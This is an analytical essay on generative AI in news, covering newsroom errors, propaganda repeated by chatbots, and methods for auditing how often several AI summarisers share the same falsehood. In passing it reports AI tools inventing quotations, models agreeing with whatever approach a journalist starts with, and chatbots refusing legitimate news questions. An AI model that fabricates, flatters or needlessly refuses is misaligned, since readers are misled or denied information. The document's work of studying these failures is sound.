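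In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran three detectors on more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 and counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two detectors flagged it. The share of fully AI-generated opinion articles in local outlets was about ten times as high in 2023–2024 as in 2020–2022, while major outlets changed much less. The local increase is so large partly because the earlier share was close to zero, and some of the earlier cases were probably false positives.

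The same study suggests that AI makes local and national writing more alike. On one measure of vocabulary, the gap between local and major outlets was 11.7 points for human-written paragraphs and 2.0 points for AI-written ones. The AI-written paragraphs named fewer people and groups. However, the researchers chose about 600 paragraphs that GPTZero had classified most confidently, and this selection may exaggerate the differences between human and AI writing.

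### Favourite words in 34 languages

Researchers can also look for AI's influence by counting words across the whole news supply, without judging individual articles. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, first identified words that a model overuses. He gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language, all from 2020 and 2021, and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the words the model overused most in 24 of the 34 languages.

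Juzek then took the 20 most overused words in each language and counted them in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024 they became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average rise of 15.1%. As a comparison, use of words that had been equally common in the model's writing and people's fell by 4.5%.

This fits the view that AI wording is reaching print in many countries, but the counts can't show how. Some journalists may have published AI text, and others may have picked up words from reading it. Some of the change in wording may also reflect a change in the news, since the earlier period fell in the pandemic. Shared vocabulary doesn't imply shared mistakes, since two papers can both use "emphasize" and still print different dates for the same event.

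### AI as a research tool

Detectors and word counts can't identify a reporter who uses AI only for research. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) asked 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia about their use of AI. One journalist in China now uses ChatGPT and Claude for the background research she used to do with keyword searches. When she looked into a subject she had written about before, the results were all her own earlier coverage. Another participant found that a promising source was an obscure outlet reposting someone else's material.

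Both journalists noticed the problem, but someone new to the subject might have taken the first journalist's articles for a fair picture of what was known, or counted the repost as a second source.

Using AI for research can also narrow reporting in less visible ways. The same journalist's tools found nothing in Arabic about a Middle Eastern foundation and could not read the WeChat accounts where many Chinese companies publish announcements. Another participant noticed that models tend to agree with whatever approach the journalist starts with.

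AI can also widen sourcing. An editor at a German public broadcaster pointed out that journalists already have poor habits, such as calling the same experts, and Yu and colleagues conclude that AI research can take them beyond those routines. The evidence is fairly thin, because the study did not compare AI research with ordinary searching. But without a chatbot, reporters often call their usual few contacts rather than search thoroughly.

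In a small test, the researchers asked three AI systems a question whose answer was in a German investigation that anyone could read online. Two failed to find the relevant figures and the third gave wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the web address, all three answered correctly, so the earlier errors came from failing to find the article.

Nine of the 16 participants described faults such as invented information or missing context. They mostly treated these as accuracy problems to fix with a better prompt or a check against the original. Such checks can't reveal a relevant source that the AI never showed. Newsrooms also may not know which models their reporters depend on. The German editor, for example, used a personal AI assistant because her employer's approved tool lacked features she needed.

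### Four mistakes, from source to correction

Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026) is a list of newsroom mistakes involving AI, kept by the trade magazine Press Gazette. In one of the best-known cases, in May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer both published a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. The list came from a single supplier, King Features, a Hearst-owned company that sells ready-made content. A freelancer had used AI to prepare it, and a "handful" of American publications had used it. The Sun-Times printed the list without review by its editorial team or a label showing that it came from outside the paper.

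Hearst's own newspapers had one of the lowest rates of AI use in the audit, but another part of the company supplied AI text to papers Hearst didn't own. After the error was discovered, the Sun-Times removed the section from its electronic edition and began requiring licensed material to meet the paper's own standards and carry a label. King Features ended its relationship with the freelancer. The episode closely resembles a mistake in wire copy, except that the supplier didn't know how its contributor had produced the text.

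One tool can also serve many newspapers. The American chain McClatchy has an AI system that rewrites its reporters' stories for different audiences. According to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), a rewritten Sacramento Bee article about allegations against the politician Eric Swalwell mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused him. The original article's reporters had reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, but missed the mistake. The newspaper removed the line after somebody noticed the error, but did not publish a correction. McClatchy said the change clarified which anonymous witness had made a statement.

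Rewriting can lose information even when it introduces no mistakes. Yu and colleagues had models adapt 12 articles for five kinds of reader. The adaptations kept the main idea but only about 75% of the points the researchers considered essential. Instructing the models to preserve the meaning raised that share by only about five percentage points. Versions for different readers also left out different points.

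On 14 April 2026 The New York Times published an article about Canadian politics that included a scathing quotation about "turncoats" who had switched parties, which the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, had never said. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it. A reader queried the quotation on social media the next day, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The newspaper corrected the article on 1 May, replacing the quotation with a real, milder one from a different speech.

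For 17 days, anyone looking for Poilievre's opinion of defectors could have found the invented words in one of the world's most trusted newspapers. A chatbot that retrieved the article during that time could have quoted them accurately, with a working link. It is unknown whether any chatbot did, but an audit that checks summaries against their sources would have marked that answer as correct.

Using several AI products does not prevent errors if nobody opens the original. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini to summarise reports for his blog about journalism, then wrote from the summaries. A journalist for the Dutch newspaper NRC, which Vandermeersch had once edited, found that 15 of 53 posts contained quotations he could not verify. Vandermeersch had noticed invented quotations in two articles in late 2025 but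 did not correct them until NRC exposed the problem in March 2026. One of the people he had misquoted responded in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), which describes fake quotations from journalists and academics as a growing problem.

These cases can't show how common such mistakes are, because they include only the ones somebody discovered. An invented book or quotation is relatively easy to expose, since a reader can look for the book and the supposed speaker can deny the words. A wrong date in a story about a distant council might never reach a reader who knows the right one.

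### How an article becomes a credential

People can complete the last step of the loop without a search engine. A writer called Daniel Robson, apparently an AI-generated persona, appeared more than two dozen times in Canadian news outlets. The magazine Policy Options accepted an article from him partly because other publications had already published him. Its editor, Les Perreaux, called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". Several of the outlets have since removed his articles. The Ottawa Citizen now requires new opinion writers to meet one of its journalists in person.

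People who plant claims can exploit the same habit. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts in Iran whose operators had placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under seven fake names. The Port St Joe Star in Florida ran one of them because it came through a think tank that regularly supplied the paper with columns. The Star has since taken the article down, but Tobitt found what appeared to be the same article still online at another Florida paper, the Apalachicola Times, where a search could find it.

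A planted claim can look well supported in search results even if only one group is behind it. Reputable newspapers have no reason to report an event that never happened, so a search for it may find only that group's own websites. Five of these sites provide no more evidence than one.

In 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, gave ten chatbots 57 prompts based on 19 false stories from a Russian network of 167 websites. The network used AI to generate content, and several of its sites posed as local American newspapers. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reports that the chatbots repeated the false stories 32% of the time and often cited the fake newspapers as reliable.

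This is the closest the evidence comes to a complete loop, since AI produced text for the sites and other AI systems then cited those sites. But the case began with a deliberate lie, not a faulty summary, and NewsGuard's suggestion that the chatbots' own technology probably helped create the stories is an inference.

How often chatbots repeat false claims depends partly on how often they decline to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating false claims in NewsGuard's tests rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. In 2024 most chatbots declined many questions about news and politics, but in 2025 they answered every prompt. Companies had also added web search, which makes answers more current but can bring in false claims from the pages it finds.

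The language of a question can also change which websites a chatbot relies on. For *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), NewsGuard tested 11 AI tools on ten false claims favourable to China. The tools repeated the claims in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to differences in the sources and systems the tools use in each language. With only ten claims, one or two unusual ones could account for much of it.

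Four chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT in 35% of their answers about foreign policy, according to research reported in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Some of those citations may only have supported a statement of what a government had said, so the figure does not measure how often the chatbots repeated falsehoods.

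### A test of propaganda

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard in August 2026. The article is itself an example of AI text in the news. AI drafted it and Abu-Fadel edited it, according to the trade site that published it. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

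| What NPR examined | Number | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| First pages of ordinary search results | 120 | 18 (15%) |
| AI summaries above search results | 62 | A higher rate than for ordinary results |

The chatbots debunked the false story roughly three-quarters of the time, and all six did so for the monastery. NPR counted an answer as a failure only if the chatbot didn't challenge the story at all, so some of the remaining answers weren't failures. It counted an ordinary search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The two failure rates therefore measure somewhat different things, and a reader still has to open the right link to benefit from a successful search.

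The AI summaries debunked most of the stories but failed more often than the links below them. Google showed an AI Overview for 27 of the 30 questions, and most of these were right. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those failed. DuckDuckGo's results fell between the two. Bing probably accounts for much of the poor overall result, but far more people see Google's summaries.

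Google objected that the questions were rare, and that many of the answers NPR had classed as failures still gave useful context and links. The first point is reasonable, since few people ask why Ukraine bombed its own monastery unless they have already come across the false story, but those people are the ones who most need a correction.

The chatbots' total of 12 failures doesn't show how many errors they shared. If the failures were spread thinly across the 30 questions, someone who checked a second chatbot would nearly always have found the truth. But the total would also be 12 if all six chatbots had failed on the same two stories, and then a second chatbot would not have helped with either.

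A model can also reject a story without identifying where it came from. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI later answered that it couldn't confirm the claim's numbers, but a reader who had seen only the first answer would have thought that a respected magazine supported them.

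Corrections can also return to the summariser. Abu-Fadel reports research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others on false stories that had little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the rest. The researchers think the fact-checks may have helped, perhaps partly by entering the models' training data, although fact-checkers may also have chosen stories that were easier to disprove. Fact-checkers are unlikely to address an error as local as a false closing date for one town's maternity ward.

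## How to measure shared errors

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the latest BBC News reports over two weeks in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of them correctly and Grok 4 answered 95.0%, so Gemini was wrong on about 92 questions and Grok on 105. These scores don't show how many questions both chatbots got wrong. We would expect about five if their errors were unrelated, but the number could be anywhere from zero to about 92.

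To count shared errors, an auditor has to give every system the same stories, as Xia and colleagues did with three browsers, and keep the results for each story. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that chatbots from all four companies in their test made similar mistakes on Hindi questions. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. English-language sources give 10% to 12%, so a chatbot that relied on them got the question wrong. The researchers have released their data, so somebody could count how often two chatbots made the same mistake.

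### Choosing the stories

An audit needs to include routine stories, breaking stories, local stories and stories that the publisher later corrected. Error rates differ so much between these groups that a sample from only one would be of little use for estimating the others.

Breaking news is hard to include in an audit because somebody has to write the questions on the day. The EBU and BBC chose theirs well in advance to coordinate 22 broadcasters, and acknowledge that few of the stories were still developing quickly as a result. Suzgun and colleagues instead had a language model write new questions every day from that day's reports. But they used only BBC articles, which search engines find easily. Even so, the chatbots' failures to find the right information clustered around very local details, so an audit without small local outlets would probably miss many errors.

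Because nobody knows in advance which stories will need correcting, the auditor has to ask the model about every story when it appears, save the answers, and ask again about any story the publisher corrects. An audit that began in May 2026 could easily have missed the invented quotation from Pierre Poilievre, because The New York Times had corrected its article by then.

### Recording what was known

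For each story, the auditor saves the articles available at the time and records when each version appeared, to the hour. The EBU and BBC told their 271 reviewers to judge every answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that later developments wouldn't count against it. The date may not be precise enough for a death toll that rises during the day.

Each claim needs two checks: whether the cited article supports it, and whether it was true. An audit that only compares summaries with their sources will miss any mistake that came from the source.

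Mistakes in the auditor's records can also make errors look shared. In one question, Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots for the length of the border between India and Bangladesh. The BBC article gave 2,500 miles, while the usual figure of 4,096 km matched a different option. The researchers treated the article's figure as correct, so all the chatbots that chose the usual figure appeared to have made the same mistake.

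### Asking the systems

The auditor puts the same request to every system at about the same time, in a new conversation, and repeats it. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), which sets out methods for auditing chatbots' answers about elections, recommends asking each question at least twice. It also advises changing only one thing at a time, such as the language, while keeping the location, browser and settings the same.

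Asking a chatbot the same question twice can show that its answers vary, but it is a poor way to estimate how often a mistake occurs. If the chatbot misreports the council vote in 30% of its answers, there is a 49% chance that both answers will be correct. With ten answers, the chance of missing the mistake falls to about 3%.

The auditor should then repeat the test with different accounts, languages and countries, because a fixed set-up can produce shared errors. Suzgun and colleagues sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which they say may have made Hindi questions bring up English-language pages more often than they would have in India. In the EBU and BBC study, many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks during the test, so the assistants could use articles that they might not have found for ordinary users.

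Some requests should contain a mistake, because readers' questions sometimes do. A resident who has heard a false rumour may ask why the council voted to close the ward. When Suzgun and colleagues added small factual errors to questions about American and Canadian news, the accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The same rumour could therefore lead several chatbots to give the same wrong answer, even if they have little else in common.

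### Coding each claim

Next, coders split each summary into separate claims and compare them with the saved articles. Suppose the article says that the council voted on Tuesday to keep the ward open until March and then review the decision, according to the council's leader. A chatbot produces this summary: "The hospital's director said the council voted on Tuesday to close the ward in March, after weeks of protest." The coders would record:

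- **Supported:** the council voted on Tuesday.
- **Contradicted:** the ward will close in March.
- **Unsupported:** the vote followed weeks of protest.
- **Wrong attribution:** the information came from the hospital's director.
- **Omitted:** the council will review the decision.

To code omissions fairly, coders have to list the article's essential points before they see any summaries. Otherwise they may not recognise a point as essential if every summary leaves it out.

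The EBU and BBC have published a much more detailed coding scheme, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025). It lists four things a good answer needs: accuracy, context, a clear distinction between opinion and fact, and proper sourcing. It also describes 38 kinds of fault under seven headings, with examples from the broadcasters' tests.

| Heading | Kinds of fault | Example |
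|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | Copilot said NATO had 30 members, relying on a 2023 article, when it had 32 |
| Direct quotations | 4 | ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as saying "stupid trade war", which were not his exact words |
| Context | 3 | Perplexity mixed opposing sides' claims about Ukraine and NATO without saying whose they were |
| Opinion and fact | 2 | Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact |
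| Added opinion | 1 | ChatGPT called Trump's tariff calculations "simplistic" and cited the broadcaster RTBF, which had not used the word |
| Sourcing | 14 | Perplexity credited RTBF with reports that came almost entirely from news agencies |
| Operation | 6 | Copilot refused to discuss a major criminal case in Norway |

The toolkit is useful for its purpose, which is finding what is wrong with an answer. It has no category for a falsehood that appears in two assistants' answers, and no way to record how many people saw it or for how long. Some of its categories help to trace shared errors, particularly the one for agency reports credited to the outlet that republished them.

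Two answers can be put in the same error category without sharing an error. For example, Copilot's outdated answer about NATO membership and ChatGPT's outdated answer about the pope both count as "out-of-date information", but neither would support the other's mistake.

### Grouping identical falsehoods

Coders need to write each falsehood as a plain sentence, such as "The council has decided to close the ward in March." Two answers go in the same group if that sentence describes the mistake in both, however differently they word it. An answer that says the ward has already closed goes in another group. The coders should not know which product each answer came from, since they might otherwise look harder for similarities between products from the same company.

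Multiple-choice questions make shared errors easy to identify, because two systems that pick the same wrong option have made the same mistake. But they also make agreement more likely and can hide errors. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options in a one-day test, accuracy across the six chatbots fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an auditor asks two summarisers, A and B, about 1,000 stories. A is wrong on 60, B is wrong on 50, and both are wrong on 24. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect B to be wrong on 5% of the 60 stories that A got wrong, which is three stories, so they share 21 more errors than expected.

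The correlation compares the share of stories that both got wrong with the share expected by chance:

Correlation = (both − A × B) / √[A(1 − A) × B(1 − B)]

Here A is 0.06, B is 0.05 and "both" is 0.024, so the correlation is about 0.41.

But 100 of the stories were breaking news, on which both summarisers made errors much more often. The auditor can calculate the expected number of shared errors separately for breaking news and for the other stories, then add the results.

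| Stories | Number | A wrong | B wrong | Both wrong | Expected by chance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, treated alike | 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 24 | 3.0 | 21.0 |
| Breaking | 100 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Other | 900 | 20 | 15 | 4 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Breaking and other, added together | 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 24 | 14.3 | 9.7 |

More than half of the excess has gone, so difficulty alone explains much of the overlap, as it did in the earlier example of an exam with easy and hard questions.

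The adjustment makes no difference to readers. If someone gets a false answer from A and checks it with B, B will also be wrong in 24 cases out of 60, or 40%, whatever the cause. It is even more useful for readers to know how often B repeats A's falsehood. If coders find the same falsehood in 16 of those 24 cases, B will appear to confirm A's mistake in 16 cases out of 60, or 27%.

The summarisers' individual error rates account for the 14.3 joint errors expected by chance. The excess of 9.7 suggests that the summarisers share something, such as a model or a source, or that some stories within each group were harder than others. For example, early reports of an earthquake are probably harder to summarise than a football result, so dividing the stories into narrower groups might reduce the excess again.

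An auditor can adjust too much for difficulty. Suppose A and B do badly on breaking news because both rely on the same hurried agency reports. Treating breaking news as simply difficult would then remove part of the shared cause that the auditor wanted to find. Because the choice of baseline can change the conclusion, Jo and colleagues advise researchers to decide on theoretical grounds what agreement to treat as normal, then check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. They also say it is still unclear what baseline would suit free-form text. For news, auditors could check how often newspapers got the same stories wrong, which would measure difficulty independently of the summarisers.

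### Weighting by audience

The example counts every story and both summarisers equally, but their audiences may differ greatly in size. To estimate the harm from one falsehood, the auditor multiplies each summariser's share of the audience by the share of its answers that contain the falsehood, then adds the results. Suppose 70% of the people who ask about the council vote use A and 20% use B. If A gives the false date in 60% of its answers and B in 30%, about 48% of the people asking will receive it. The auditor then multiplies this percentage by the number of people who asked to estimate how many received the false date.

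A simple average across chatbots can misrepresent the accuracy most people receive. The six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested had an average accuracy of 88.1%, but the two lowest scores (85.0% and 69.0%) were for models from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot.

### Tracing the error into later articles

After finding a falsehood, the auditor searches for it in later articles. A program that looks for repeated sequences of words, like the one Nicholls used, can find copied sentences, but people have to look for paraphrases. Invented quotations are the easiest errors to trace, because two writers are very unlikely to invent the same one independently. A wrong date is much harder to trace, because a reporter could make the same mistake without using a chatbot.

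The auditor also has to search earlier articles, in case the summariser copied the error from one of them. For example, Radio-Canada's reviewer thought ChatGPT's misquotation of Trudeau probably came from earlier news reports. Trudeau had called the trade war "a very stupid thing to do", and several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war.

The sources that chatbots cite may reveal the loop more directly. In one answer to the BBC about Greenland, Gemini cited a shared Gemini conversation. In another, to the Italian broadcaster Rai, it cited a site that publishes AI-generated news posts. Neither example shows an error passing through the loop, but auditors could look for one by saving every cited page.

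### How many stories an audit needs

Joint errors are rare, so an audit large enough to measure accuracy may be too small to measure them. In the worked example, 24 joint errors in 1,000 stories give a rate of 2.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 3.6%. The auditor would need about 16,000 stories to estimate the true rate to within a tenth of its value.

Finding no joint errors in a sample is also weak evidence that the summarisers make none. As a rule of thumb, if an event doesn't occur in n cases, its true rate could be as high as 3/n. After 1,000 stories without a joint error, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is what the two summarisers in the example would produce if their errors were unrelated.

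Showing that some excess exists takes fewer stories. With the error rates in the example, chance alone would produce an average of 14.3 joint errors, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The observed 24 is four standard deviations above that average, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

An auditor can save effort by sampling more of the stories whose summaries are likely to contain errors. A sample of 500 breaking stories and 500 others, with the results weighted back to their real proportions, would give a margin of error for the joint error rate about a third smaller than that from 1,000 stories picked at random.

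Measuring shared errors requires many different stories, not just many answers to the same questions. The EBU and BBC study rated 2,709 answers to only 30 questions. That is enough to show serious problems in the answers to those questions in many languages, but not to estimate how often two assistants fail together across the news as a whole. Several stories about one earthquake should count for less than the same number of unrelated stories, because a single misunderstanding can affect them all.

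### Checking an AI judge

Few auditors could afford to have people grade 16,000 stories, each with several summaries, so they will probably use an AI judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct its results using a smaller set of answers that people have also graded. The human grades provide two figures: the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (a) and the share of wrong answers that it rejects (b). Then:

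True share correct = (share the judge accepts + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 97% of correct summaries, rejects 80% of wrong ones and accepts 93% of all the summaries in the audit. The formula gives a true share of correct summaries of 94.8%, so the error rate is about 5.2%, lower than the 7% of summaries the judge rejected. The judge wrongly rejected more summaries than it wrongly accepted, because far more of the summaries were correct.

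The correction's accuracy depends on the human-graded sample. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Even with an unlimited number of AI-graded answers, people would have to grade about 200 to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. An interval that wide would be far too imprecise for a joint error rate of 2.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that a single correction can fail if the judge makes different mistakes on different models' answers. People should therefore grade some summaries from every product in the audit.

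Correcting each summariser's error rate doesn't correct the number of joint errors. If the AI judge misunderstands a story, it may wrongly mark both summaries as false. If it believes the same falsehood as both summarisers, it will miss the joint error. Using several judges may not help much, because AI judges can share mistakes too. In Suzgun and colleagues' one-day test, all three judges agreed on 805 of the 850 free-form answers, but the researchers accept that this is no replacement for human grading.

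Human coders are probably most useful for checking every story on which the judge finds a joint error, plus a random sample of the rest. At least two coders should grade each summary separately, so that the auditor can see how often they disagree. The random sample has to be fairly large. Suppose the judge finds 24 joint errors, and people check 100 of the other 976 stories without finding another. By the rule of three, the judge could still have missed joint errors in up to 3% of those 976 stories, or about 29, which is more than it found.

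### Scoring diversity

An audit of errors won't detect summaries that are all accurate but emphasise the same things. To detect these, the auditor needs to score topics, named sources, wording and viewpoint separately. The auditor also needs to compare the summaries with the original articles, since the summaries may be similar only because the articles were.

The auditor can adapt the earlier formula for the effective number of sources to measure how varied the topics are. Suppose 70% of answers about homelessness focus on building homes, 20% on benefits and 10% on rent controls. The squares of these shares add up to 0.54, and 1 divided by 0.54 is about 1.9. The answers cover three topics but are only about as varied as answers split evenly between two.

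A simple way to measure overlap in named sources is to divide the number of people and organisations named in both summaries by the number named in either. If one summary names the council leader, the hospital director and a midwife, and the other names only the first two, the overlap is two-thirds.

Counting the websites that chatbots cite is less reliable, because two websites may carry the same agency report, which the auditor should count as one source. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude never did, so they used different websites, but they may still have relied on the same agency reports. Some products make this difficult to check. Gemini's citations were redirect links that the researchers could not trace automatically to the original pages.

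Similarity in wording is the easiest kind to measure, because a program can calculate how many words two texts share, but it is a poor guide to meaning. "The ward will close in March" and "The ward will not close in March" share six of their seven different words, a similarity of 86%, but contradict each other. "March is the maternity unit's last month" repeats the first sentence's false claim, but its similarity to that sentence is only 18%. More advanced programs that compare meanings handle paraphrase better, but they can still give a high score to two sentences that contradict each other about the same subject.

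Measuring viewpoint requires human judgement. Coders can record how each summary frames the story, such as the problem it identifies and the remedy it suggests, then count the different combinations. They should leave out unsupported claims, since an invented protest would otherwise make a summary seem more original. A low count isn't always bad, because every summary of a council vote should give the same result. Variety is useful only where people can reasonably see the story differently.

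### What only the companies know

An outside audit can estimate how often a chatbot gives the auditor a false answer, but not how many other people received the same answer. Only the company knows which answers its product displayed, to how many people, and for how long.

Without records of how many people received each answer, an auditor can't distinguish a falsehood that reached 50 people from one that reached five million. Suppose a search engine gives the wrong closing date at 9 a.m. and the right one at noon. The wrong answer may have disappeared a minute after the first check or a minute before the second. Hourly checks would narrow the gap, but they wouldn't show how many people had searched in the meantime. If two test accounts receive identical wording, the service may have stored one answer for everybody, or the model may have produced the same short sentence twice.

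Companies also know which model wrote each answer and which articles it retrieved. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, used free products without logging in, to limit personalisation. This made it harder to record which models answered, and paying customers may have received different answers. Its results cover only June and July 2026. The EBU (2025) has called for continuous independent monitoring of AI assistants and is looking for ways to repeat its own research regularly. This would help track changes over time but would not supply the missing audience figures.

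Some of this information may soon become available in Europe. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the EU's main law on online platforms (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT's search feature had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI will have to commission an independent audit at least once a year and give approved researchers access to data for certain studies of systemic risks. According to Vermeulen's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, these duties begin in January 2027. It is not yet clear whether researchers will get records of the answers people saw. To measure the reach of a falsehood, they would need only a count of how often it appeared and when, not anyone's private conversations.

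## Ways to limit shared errors

A shared error can come from the article a summariser retrieves or from the model that condenses it. Some safeguards address only one of these sources. Others don't prevent the error but make it more likely that someone will notice it or that the company can correct it.

### More brands, more models, more reports

Ten chatbots can give a town far fewer than ten independent accounts of the council vote. Suppose the report that a chatbot retrieves is wrong about 3% of stories, and its model misreads 2% of stories whichever report it gets. Different reports' mistakes are unrelated, and so are different models'. Two chatbots will then both be wrong about this share of stories:

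| The two chatbots use | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| The same model and the same report | 4.9% |
| The same model and different reports | 2.1% |
| Different models and the same report | 3.0% |
| Different models and different reports | 0.2% |

Adding brands that use the same model can't bring the figure below 2%, and adding models that summarise the same wire report can't bring it below 3%. The last row is too optimistic for real chatbots because their models share some mistakes.

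AI products with different brand names may use the same underlying model. Apple has agreed to use Google's Gemini in a new version of its assistant Siri, according to a news report cited by KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University. Brands may also come to share search data. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, lets chatbots with a search function qualify for access to Google's search data. More companies could then compete with Google, but they might put the same articles first.

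A company that wants a second model should test several candidates on the same news stories and pick the one that is least often wrong together with the first model. The choice can matter a lot, since joint errors varied widely between pairs of models in the study by Gorbett and colleagues. Joint errors are a better guide than the correlation between the models' errors, because a poor model can have a low correlation with a good one just by making many extra mistakes. Testing is expensive because joint errors are rare, and the company has to repeat it whenever either model changes.

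To reduce errors that come from the articles, a summariser can group those based on the same report and count each group once. Text matching finds near-copies, and agency credits identify some of the other articles that share a source, but a thorough rewrite with no credit will still be counted as a second source. If only one reporter attended the council meeting, no search will find another account, though the summary can at least include a note that it relies on a single report. There is little evidence that this approach catches errors, since the Danish simulation of combined articles measured variety, not accuracy.

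### What training can do

Cohen and colleagues ask how a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that are seldom all wrong about the same case. Retraining can help with failures that come from chance, but not with those that come from gaps in the data.

Filling a gap can take a lot of data. Suppose one document in 10,000 describes an unusual council procedure, in which a vote to "receive" a closure plan only means that councillors have read it. A random training set of 10,000 documents has a 37% chance of containing no example, and every model trained on it may then report that the council approved the closure. With 20,000 documents the chance is 14%, and it takes about 46,000 to bring it down to 1%. In general, if such cases make up a share p of the whole and the dataset has N documents, the chance of missing them all is:

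(1 − p)^N

Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data. A developer who already knows about the gap can do better by adding the missing kind of document than by collecting documents at random.

Developers typically start a model from random settings and feed it data in random order, so two training runs on the same data produce different models. The proof that retraining helps applies to "replicable" methods, which nearly always produce the same model from different datasets if the random choices are the same. With such a method, the particular dataset has little influence on which cases the model gets wrong, so retraining with new random choices is almost an independent attempt. If these choices give each run a 20% chance of misjudging a case, three runs will all misjudge it roughly 0.8% of the time.

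A developer can also split the data and train a separate model on each part. If this makes the models' errors independent, two models that are each wrong about a case 20% of the time will both be wrong 4% of the time. But each model has less data to learn from, so its own error rate may rise.

These theorems cover programs that sort cases into two classes, not ones that write summaries. They also assume the harm to avoid is models failing together, which fits someone who can apply for a loan at several banks. But a reader who uses only one chatbot gains nothing from a better second model they never see.

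### Varying the answers

A company can reduce shared errors within one product by having the model write a new answer each time instead of reusing a stored one, though this takes more computing time. This method helps only with mistakes that vary from one answer to the next.

The company can also have the model write five drafts and use the version of events that most of them agree on. This reduces occasional mistakes, but it makes the model repeat its usual mistakes more consistently. If the model misreads the council vote in 30% of drafts, the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time. If it misreads the vote in 80% of drafts, the majority will be wrong about 94% of the time.

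Variation is easier to defend in framing than in facts. If some summaries of the vote open with the cost and others with the 40-minute journey to the next ward, no one reads anything false, and neighbours who compare summaries will find that the story has two sides.

### When a less accurate second model is worth having

Suppose one summariser serves the whole town, gives everyone the same answer and is wrong about 2% of stories. Its owner gives half the readers a second model, which is wrong 5% of the time, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.3. The chance that both are wrong is:

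0.02 × 0.05 + 0.3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.95) = about 0.010

The second column of figures shows the result for 1,000 stories. The third shows another way to use the same two models, in which both summarise every story. The company publishes a summary if the two agree, and a person checks the story if they don't.

| Out of 1,000 stories | One model | Half the readers each | Second model as a check |
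|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody misled | 980 | 940 | 990 |
| Half the town misled | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Everyone misled | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Average share misled | 2% | 3.5% | 1% |
| Stories a person must check | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Splitting the town's readers between two models halves the number of stories that mislead everyone, but adds 50 that mislead half the town. This reduces total harm only if misleading everyone is more than about five times as harmful as misleading half. Even if harm grows with the square of the number of people misled, misleading the whole town is only four times as harmful, so the town would be better off with a single model.

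A false all-clear during a tsunami warning might meet the condition, because people who believe it may still leave when they see their neighbours leaving. A false report of a petrol shortage probably doesn't. If half the town can empty the pumps, splitting the readers raises the number of shortages from 20 to 60.

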